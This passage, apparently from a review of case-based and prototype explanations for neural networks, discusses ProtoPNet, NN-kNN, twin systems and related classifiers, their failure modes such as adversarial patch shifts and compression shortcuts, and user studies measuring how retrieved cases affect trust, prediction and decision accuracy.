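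The strength of this reply depends on the decision. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that interpretable models are probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or where people can check or change the result afterwards. A surveyor who will inspect the house anyway may only want some comparable sales to start from. In a parole decision, nobody can know the right answer in advance, and a prisoner who is shown that similar people were arrested again still can't tell whether the network used information it shouldn't have.

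### What the list of cases leaves out

Networks that retrieve cases internally avoid the problem of a second model, since the cases they activate produce the prediction. But a short list of top cases can omit the ones that decided the vote, as it did for the review "I loved looking at this movie".

In another example from *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, the network rates a sentence as neutral. The two displayed cases are a negative sentence with an activation of 0.171 and a positive one with an activation of 0.154. If their case weights are positive, both counted against the answer. Deleting them would then lower the totals for "negative" and "positive" without changing the total for "neutral", so "neutral" would win more easily.

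Such a display shows that the network found the sentence hard to classify, but not why it chose "neutral". A program could instead list the cases that added most to the winning total next to the strongest cases against it. It could rank both by their votes, since case weights can override similarity.

#### Distances that people can read

Even a complete list of votes doesn't explain why the network treated the cases as similar. If NN-kNN works on named raw features, the user can follow that step too. Suppose it compares flats by floor area and distance from the city centre, and has learned weights of 0.05 per square metre and 2 per kilometre for a certain stored flat. If the query flat is 10 square metres larger and half a kilometre further out, its computed distance from the stored flat is 10 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The user can see that location accounts for two-thirds of this total, and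 may think that is too much.

With latent features, NN-kNN does the same arithmetic, but the features have no names. Telling a buyer that the 73rd feature differs by 0.4 and has a weight of 1.2 does not help. The feature extractor determines what that feature represents, and it is as opaque as in any other network.

Rudin and colleagues point out that learning a distance measure for k-NN is mathematically the same as running k-NN in a learned latent space. How well a user can follow the comparison therefore depends on how complicated the learned transformation is. A weight on a named feature only stretches or shrinks one axis, while a convolutional feature extractor passes the pixels through many layers before comparing anything. There is no good alternative for photographs, because k-NN performs badly on raw pixels. ModernNCA and TabR learn latent features for tables too, which makes their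 distances hard to interpret even when every column has a name.

Rudin and colleagues accept that people may not understand the full mapping from an image to its features, but suggest that a person can still check by looking at the image that the network has extracted a particular feature. If ProtoPNet matches a bird's head to another head, the user can see that both are heads. This works only if the network's measure of similarity agrees with the user's.

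### When the network's similarity is not visible

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested that assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when people do. If the network matches patches on some other basis, the user would have to understand its latent features, which the prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary. They trained ProtoPNets with three different feature extractors on the dataset of 200 bird species and found that the networks sometimes matched patches that look different to people and sometimes failed to match patches that look alike.

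The first experiment started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible part of it, such as the bird's head. An algorithm then searched for pixel changes that would make the prototype match a different place. It could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people could not see. In one example, the network still named the right species after the changes, but it matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had originally given the real head.

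Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the attack on 200 images, trying to move each of the five most similar prototypes. They moved at least one for 99.5% of the images with one feature extractor and 93% with another. The rates are high partly because one success in five attempts was enough. The changes were also deliberate, and ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain them. The experiment shows that a high similarity score does not guarantee a visible resemblance, but it does not show how often high scores occur without one in normal use.

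Their second experiment is more worrying because the flaw it introduces could easily occur by accident. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all the training photographs of those species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that are hard for people to see. When the test photographs were compressed in the same way, the three networks were about 80% to 82% accurate. With the original test photographs, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%, and prototypes that had matched strongly often no longer did.

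The networks had evidently learned to recognise compression as well as birds. The explanations did not reveal this, because they still showed one bird's head next to another. A hospital could create the same problem by collecting most of its cancer scans from one machine and most of its healthy scans from another. Removing any displayed prototype would change the scores, so each would pass the deletion test, but a doctor looking at the pictures would misunderstand why it had matched.

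Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet, but any method that compares latent features could fail in this way, including NN-kNN and a twin that searches on latent features or their contributions. A row of whole images might make the fault harder to notice, because it doesn't mark any part of the image as important.

Hoffmann and colleagues reduced both problems by changing the training. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing random photographs from all species during training made compression useless as a clue. The networks then classified 76% to 78% of the original photographs correctly, close to the accuracy of the ordinary ProtoPNets, and the similarity scores became much steadier. This second remedy requires someone to suspect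 the fault first.

### Whether the highlighted region produced the match

ProtoPNet draws the box that marks a match by enlarging its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this assumes the feature extractor has kept each piece of information in its original place. But a cell in the grid can receive information from a much larger area of the photograph, so pixels outside the box may affect the match. Kenny and Keane's feature activation maps also enlarge a small grid, so they may have the same problem.

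Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they found the most strongly activated prototype and drew the usual box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, with changes chosen to weaken the match. If the explanation were correct, no change outside the box could weaken it. In ProtoPNet, the activation dropped by 23.7% on average and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

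Sacha and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, which encourages the network to rely on local details. The second passes each training image through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalises any difference between the prototype's similarity maps from the two passes. The table shows the best version for each of four networks, and the researchers chose these versions after seeing the results.

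| Network | Average drop in activation, original | Average drop in activation, repaired | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The repairs did not reduce accuracy on the unaltered photographs, but the second pass made training about 40% longer on average. They did little for ProtoPool. Covering random rectangles was enough by itself for TesNet, and it cut ProtoPNet's drop on birds to 5.0%. On cars, ProtoPNet's drop stayed at 28% with the rectangles alone and fell to 1.3% only when the penalty was added. The repaired networks are less sensitive to the rest of the image, but their design still allows them to use it.

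#### Prototypes in vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. After a few layers, the latent features at the bird's head may contain information from its wings or the background. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much these classifiers depend on this exchange by processing each explained region without the rest of the image.

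On the bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for two classifiers based on parts, by 40 for a ProtoPNet built on a transformer, by 48 for ProtoPFormer and by 82 for ProtoViT. Some of this loss must have come from giving the networks a kind of input they had never seen, so Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on separate regions. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

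They also replaced the part's own pixels with the image's average colour, and the existing models still assigned the part 75% to 95% of its original evidence. Most of that evidence must therefore have come from elsewhere.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by dividing the object into up to six parts and processing each one separately, so a part's score can depend only on its own pixels. It also processes and scores the parts in pairs, to recover information that lies in their combination. The score for a class is the exact sum of the part and pair scores. A part kept only 3% of its evidence after its pixels were replaced. The ranking of the parts by reported importance had a correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing them, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods.

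Tomczyk and colleagues also report higher average accuracy than existing explainable methods over 11 datasets, but their main model uses a larger feature extractor, which may account for some of the lead. Readers can be sure which pixels produced a score but still can't tell what the network detected in them. Its prototypes are also learned lists of numbers. The training images shown next to each part only illustrate them, so deleting one would change the display but not the answer, as in a twin system.

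### Finding out what a prototype means

Other repairs try to make the prototypes clearer without changing which regions the network uses. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* replaces the enlarged grid with Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which improves the picture and is designed to show more of how the network extracted the features.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks that use prototypical parts, recommends changing one property of the image at a time to find out whether colour or shape caused a match. If a blue wing still matches the prototype after being recoloured red, colour was probably not the reason. The review recommends this over having a vision-language model describe the prototype, because the description reflects what that second model detects in the picture. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies to these descriptions.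 The review also suggests learning separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture.

Some prototypes respond to several unrelated things. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users decide whether the image patches that activate a prototype show a single concept. If not, they sort the patches into concept A, concept B or neither, and the program uses these labels to replace the prototype with two new ones. The users then judge whether each new group of patches is more consistent than the old one. This process can separate a wing from a branch, but it would not reveal that a prototype responds to a compression mark, since people can sort patches only by what they can see.

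A prototype may also be clear but wrong for the task. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a mammogram network that learns a prototype of text, such as notes or patient IDs left on some images. Deleting the prototype can leave its class with fewer prototypes than the others and bias the network towards the other classes. In 2021 they listed as an open problem how to replace such a prototype without retraining the whole network or making it less accurate.

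## What people do with the retrieved cases

Whether a case helped to produce an answer and whether it helps the person who sees it are separate matters. A prototype can raise a bird's score and still mislead a birdwatcher. A twin's neighbours can help an estate agent spot a bad valuation even though the network never used them. Researchers who test explanations on people measure three different outcomes:

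1. Satisfaction or trust: how highly people rate the explanation or the network.
2. Ability to predict the network: whether people can tell what it will answer.
3. Quality of the joint decision: whether people who see the network's answer and the explanation decide correctly more often, for instance by rejecting wrong answers.

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A buyer who sees three similar flats may put more trust in a wrong valuation. A surveyor may learn that the network values flats with balconies much more highly, and so predict its valuations well, without knowing whether a balcony is really worth that much.

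### Mistakes on handwritten digits

The main user studies of a twin system concern a network that reads handwritten digits. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, the first with 165 participants and the second with 184. Some participants saw the network's answers together with similar training images, and others saw the answers alone. The researchers also varied the network's error rate, using 3%, 30% and 60% in the first experiment and 4%, 12%, 20% and 28% in the second.

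In both experiments, people who saw the cases rated the network's mistakes as more correct. Once the error rate rose above 4%, participants trusted the network less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable.

Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane reported three user studies of this twin in a 2021 journal article. These probably include the two experiments above, so they are not independent confirmation. Ford and Keane (2022) summarise the findings in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*. Participants who saw cases judged the network's mistakes to be "less incorrect" but still recognised them as mistakes, and the cases did not similarly affect their ratings of correct answers. Keane and colleagues add that the cases did not improve people's low opinion of a network that made errors.

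The change in ratings could benefit an engineer who is debugging the network. Similar training images make a mistake easier to understand, as with the 6 that the network read as a 0, and help the engineer know where to look for the cause. The engineer also knows the right answer, so there is no danger of accepting the wrong one.

The retrieved cases made the network's wrong answers look better to participants, whereas an explanation that helped people catch errors would make them look worse. This did little harm with digits, because the participants could read the digits themselves. It is riskier for someone who relies on the network to make a decision, such as a patient who is shown three similar scans and can't check the answer. It is reassuring, though, that the cases did not restore trust in the network as a whole. A network that is wrong 28% of the time deserves less trust than one that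 is wrong 4% of the time, and cases that hid this difference would be harmful.

Ford and Keane tested what happens when people cannot read the digits. Their 96 participants were native English speakers, who judged the network's answers for familiar digits and for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each participant saw 42 images, 18 of which the network had misread, and each of the network's answers came with three neighbours from the twin. With the Kannada digits, participants took longer and had more difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the researchers had shown them a typical example of every digit beforehand.

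All participants saw cases, so the experiment does not show whether the cases helped with either script. It does suggest that people caught the mistakes in the earlier studies largely because they already knew the digits. The cases did not make up for a lack of that knowledge.

### Classifiers that show matching patches

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that retrieve training images internally and mark the matching parts. Both use latent features from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and work in three steps:

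1. Rank the training images by how similar their overall features are to the query's, and keep the nearest 50.
2. Divide each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and reorder the 50 images by the similarity of five pairs of patches.
3. Return the most common label among the first 20 images.

EMD-Corr compares every patch of the query with every patch of the stored image, then finds the best overall matching. CHM-Corr first uses a separate network to find a match for each patch, then measures how similar the matched patches are.

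The user sees up to five of the 20 images, with the five matched patches marked in each. The display leaves out any images whose label differs from the predicted one. Users can infer whether any were left out for this reason from the confidence score, which is the predicted label's share of the 20 votes.

On birds, ResNet-50 classified 85.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 85.5% for plain k-NN, 85.0% for EMD-Corr and 83.3% for CHM-Corr. The retrieval methods did better than ResNet-50 on photographs containing a small pattern designed to make ResNet-50 label them "toaster". ResNet-50 classified 55.0% of these correctly and CHM-Corr 59.9%, but plain k-NN reached 59.3%, so most of the gain came from using neighbours rather than matching patches.

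#### How well users judged the answers

Nguyen and colleagues then recruited over 700 people online to judge whether the classifiers' answers were right. About 60 people tested each type of explanation on everyday images from ImageNet, and about 60 others tested it on images of birds. Half the answers in the pool were wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. The ResNet-50 group saw an answer and a confidence score but no explanation.

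| What users saw | Correct judgements, everyday images | Correct judgements, birds | Wrong answers rejected, birds | Right answers accepted, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| Plain k-NN, neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| EMD-Corr, neighbours with marked patches | 78.9% | 67.6% | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| CHM-Corr, neighbours with marked patches | 77.2% | 69.7% | 53.5% | 86.0% |

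(The figures of 96.3% and 50.3% follow from the overall rejection rates that Nguyen and colleagues report.)

On bird images, users of plain k-NN rejected only a third of the wrong answers, fewer than users who saw no explanation. The digit studies found a similar effect, but they measured ratings rather than decisions. Nguyen and colleagues think the neighbours mislead users because k-NN picks images that look like the query as a whole, whether or not its answer is right. In one example, k-NN and CHM-Corr both mistook a bird of the genus Sayornis for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the k-NN neighbours accepted the answer, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked patches rejected it. CHM-Corr's neighbours were more varied, and some of the marked patches contained only background, which may have made people suspicious.

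The marks seem to have helped on birds. When Nguyen and colleagues showed another group CHM-Corr's neighbours without marks, accuracy was 65.7% instead of 69.7%. For EMD-Corr it was 64.1% instead of 67.6%. On everyday images, hiding the marks made no significant difference, and users with no explanation did best. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the explanations hurt accuracy there, but also point out that each group saw different images and different mistakes. The ResNet-50 group may have seen mistakes that were easier to spot.

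#### When most answers are right

The ranking depends heavily on the 50% error rate. The classifiers were right about 85% of the time on birds. If 85 of every 100 answers were right and users still accepted and rejected answers at the rates in the table, plain k-NN users would judge about 87 correctly, users without explanations about 83, CHM-Corr users about 81 and EMD-Corr users about 80. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would judge 85 correctly.

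This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if the model's errors were rarer, which may not be true. It also counts both kinds of user mistake equally. If accepting a wrong diagnosis is much worse than sending a right one for a second opinion, CHM-Corr's users would still make better decisions. Whether marked patches lead to better decisions therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of user mistake is.

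Nguyen and colleagues also tested a more practical arrangement in which the classifier decides the images it is confident about and people judge the rest. On everyday images, each of the four classifiers in the table did better with people than alone, by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. On birds, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.8. The most accurate team on both datasets paired ResNet-50 with people who saw no explanations. It scored 88.6% on everyday images and 87.5% on birds, higher than the teams that saw retrieved cases.

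### Marked cases in a twin

Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neighbours from a post-hoc method helped people. That study gave everyone the same classifier and changed only the explanation, so its comparison with no explanation was fairer. The classifiers, images and mistakes differed between the two studies, so the results don't show that twins help people more than internal retrieval does.

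Post-hoc methods can also mark matching parts. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, find the regions of the query that mattered most to the network, then search the 50 nearest training images for the most similar region that was also important to the network. In one example, a network classified a zebra as a fence. The explanation linked the blue background and grass to similar areas in training images of fences, so the user could see that the network had learned to rely on background that happened to appear with fences.

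In their user study, the marked parts gave people a better calibrated sense of whether ambiguous classifications were correct, but whole cases without marks did not. This fits the result for birds, although this study measured people's sense of correctness, while Nguyen and colleagues scored decisions. The agreement is encouraging because one method is post hoc and the other is internal. It suggests that what a person gains from a case depends heavily on how the case is displayed, which a designer can change in either kind of system.

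A direct comparison would have to give two groups the same answers to the same queries, with equally clear displays, and vary only whether the cases had produced the answers. None of the user studies above did this. If the displays looked identical, people would probably report the same trust in both systems, since they cannot see where in the computation a case was used. A difference is more likely when people try to predict how the network will respond to a changed input or a deleted case.

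### Prototypes and the tendency to agree

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering two heat-map methods and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree runs a series of yes-or-no checks for whether a prototype appears in the image. The studies used photographs of birds with the species names hidden, so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

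In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they believed 66.0% of the right predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones, so the explanations hardly helped them tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already heard.

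The second task reduces that bias by showing four predictions side by side, each with an explanation, and asking which is correct. Guessing would give 25%. For images that the networks had classified correctly, participants chose the right prediction 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% for GradCAM, a post-hoc heat map. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks on misclassified images. With GradCAM, participants' accuracy on such images fell to 26.4%, about the level of guessing.

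Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues had argued from altered images that a network's similarity scores can differ from people's judgments, and these ratings suggest that they also differ on ordinary photographs.

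*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE groups the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, which is not how these networks reach a decision. It also calls detailed ratings of vague concepts unreliable. The first objection is serious, since a user cannot follow ProtoPNet's computation without the scores and weights. But Kim and colleagues removed these details because participants in their pilot studies found the full explanations, which also included source images and heat maps, too complicated, so a complete account may be of little use to some users.

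Participants still liked having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses, such as naming birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as driving. These choices were hypothetical, but participants were willing to give up more accuracy for explanations in high-risk uses, even though the explanations had often failed to help them spot mistakes.

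### Predicting what the network will answer

The second measure has been studied much less. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the network's prediction only for the two heat-map methods. The task should have been easy for one of them, BagNet, because it always predicts the class whose heat map has the most evidence. Participants picked BagNet's prediction from four options 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. They knew the rule but could not judge by eye which map had the largest total.

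Networks that add up votes from cases could have the same problem, since a short list of top cases can leave out the deciding votes. Ye and colleagues left a formal evaluation of NN-kNN's interpretability to future work. A simple test would be to hide the network's answer, show people the cases with their activations, and ask which label the network gave. For the film review that the network rated "positive", people would probably guess "very positive", the label of the top case.

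A little evidence supports constructed cases. Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in a program that predicts whether drinkers are over the legal alcohol limit. According to *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023), the counterfactuals were slightly better at helping people predict what the program would do. The same study raised the concern that people overestimate how well they understand causes.

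### One case, a table or a counterexample

Gates and colleagues used the same kind of task to test how a program should present its cases. Their 89 participants each judged 12 predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the limit. The program based its predictions on 85 real cases, described by features such as the amount drunk, the meal eaten and the person's build. About half of the predictions were wrong, and the participants were not told which ones.

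The program presented its evidence in four ways: the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in words, or the nearest case on each side of the limit. Participants rated how good and how convincing each explanation was, and whether they would trust the program's future decisions.

The last version, with a counterexample, received the lowest ratings. The table scored significantly higher on all three questions, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the nearest case alone, the table and the text did not differ significantly. Average ratings don't measure decisions, however, and because half the predictions were wrong, lower trust may have been the better response. A case from the other side of the limit gives people a reason to doubt the answer. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this kind of evidence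 helped CHM-Corr's users reject mistakes. A company that chose its display by ratings alone might drop the one that best exposes errors.

The ratings depended on whether the prediction was right, even after allowing for the type of explanation. Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions probably received lower ratings, but say their analysis does not settle this.

Gates and colleagues also tested whether it helps to involve people in the search. Two versions of the program asked questions one at a time until they had found the best case, and the third took all the details at once. This made no significant difference to the ratings. They find this encouraging for systems in which a neural network judges similarity, because people may feel a decision is well explained even if the similarity measure is opaque. But if people are equally satisfied whether or not they can follow the search, their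 satisfaction will not show when the search goes wrong.

Nearly all the participants had a background in science or technology, and most people know something about drinking. Earlier research suggests that the best case to show depends on the subject. Gates and colleagues report that Doyle and colleagues (2006) selected cases closer to the decision boundary than the nearest neighbour, much like the *a fortiori* cases mentioned earlier. People preferred these cases for decisions about admitting children with bronchiolitis to hospital, but not for blood alcohol or an online clinic.

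### Doctors

Medical studies show most clearly why the three measures should be kept separate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested the AICare system with nine senior and seven junior clinicians. The clinicians rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7 on average. With its help, they were significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. A study of sixteen people is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

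In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn around the relevant part of the image together with a written report. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so medical training alone does not protect people from a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

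Prinster and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing retrieved cases with other explanations than these two studies, which did not set out to do so. They studied radiologists who used AI to read X-rays. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that the radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on prototypes. They were also more willing to accept the AI's advice with the feature-based explanations, which helps only when the advice is right.

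The same paper describes research by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians said they were sceptical of advice from AI but relied on it anyway. To learn whether retrieved cases improve diagnosis, a hospital therefore has to compare how many diagnoses doctors get right with and without the cases. The comparison has to include enough of the network's mistakes to show how many the doctors catch.
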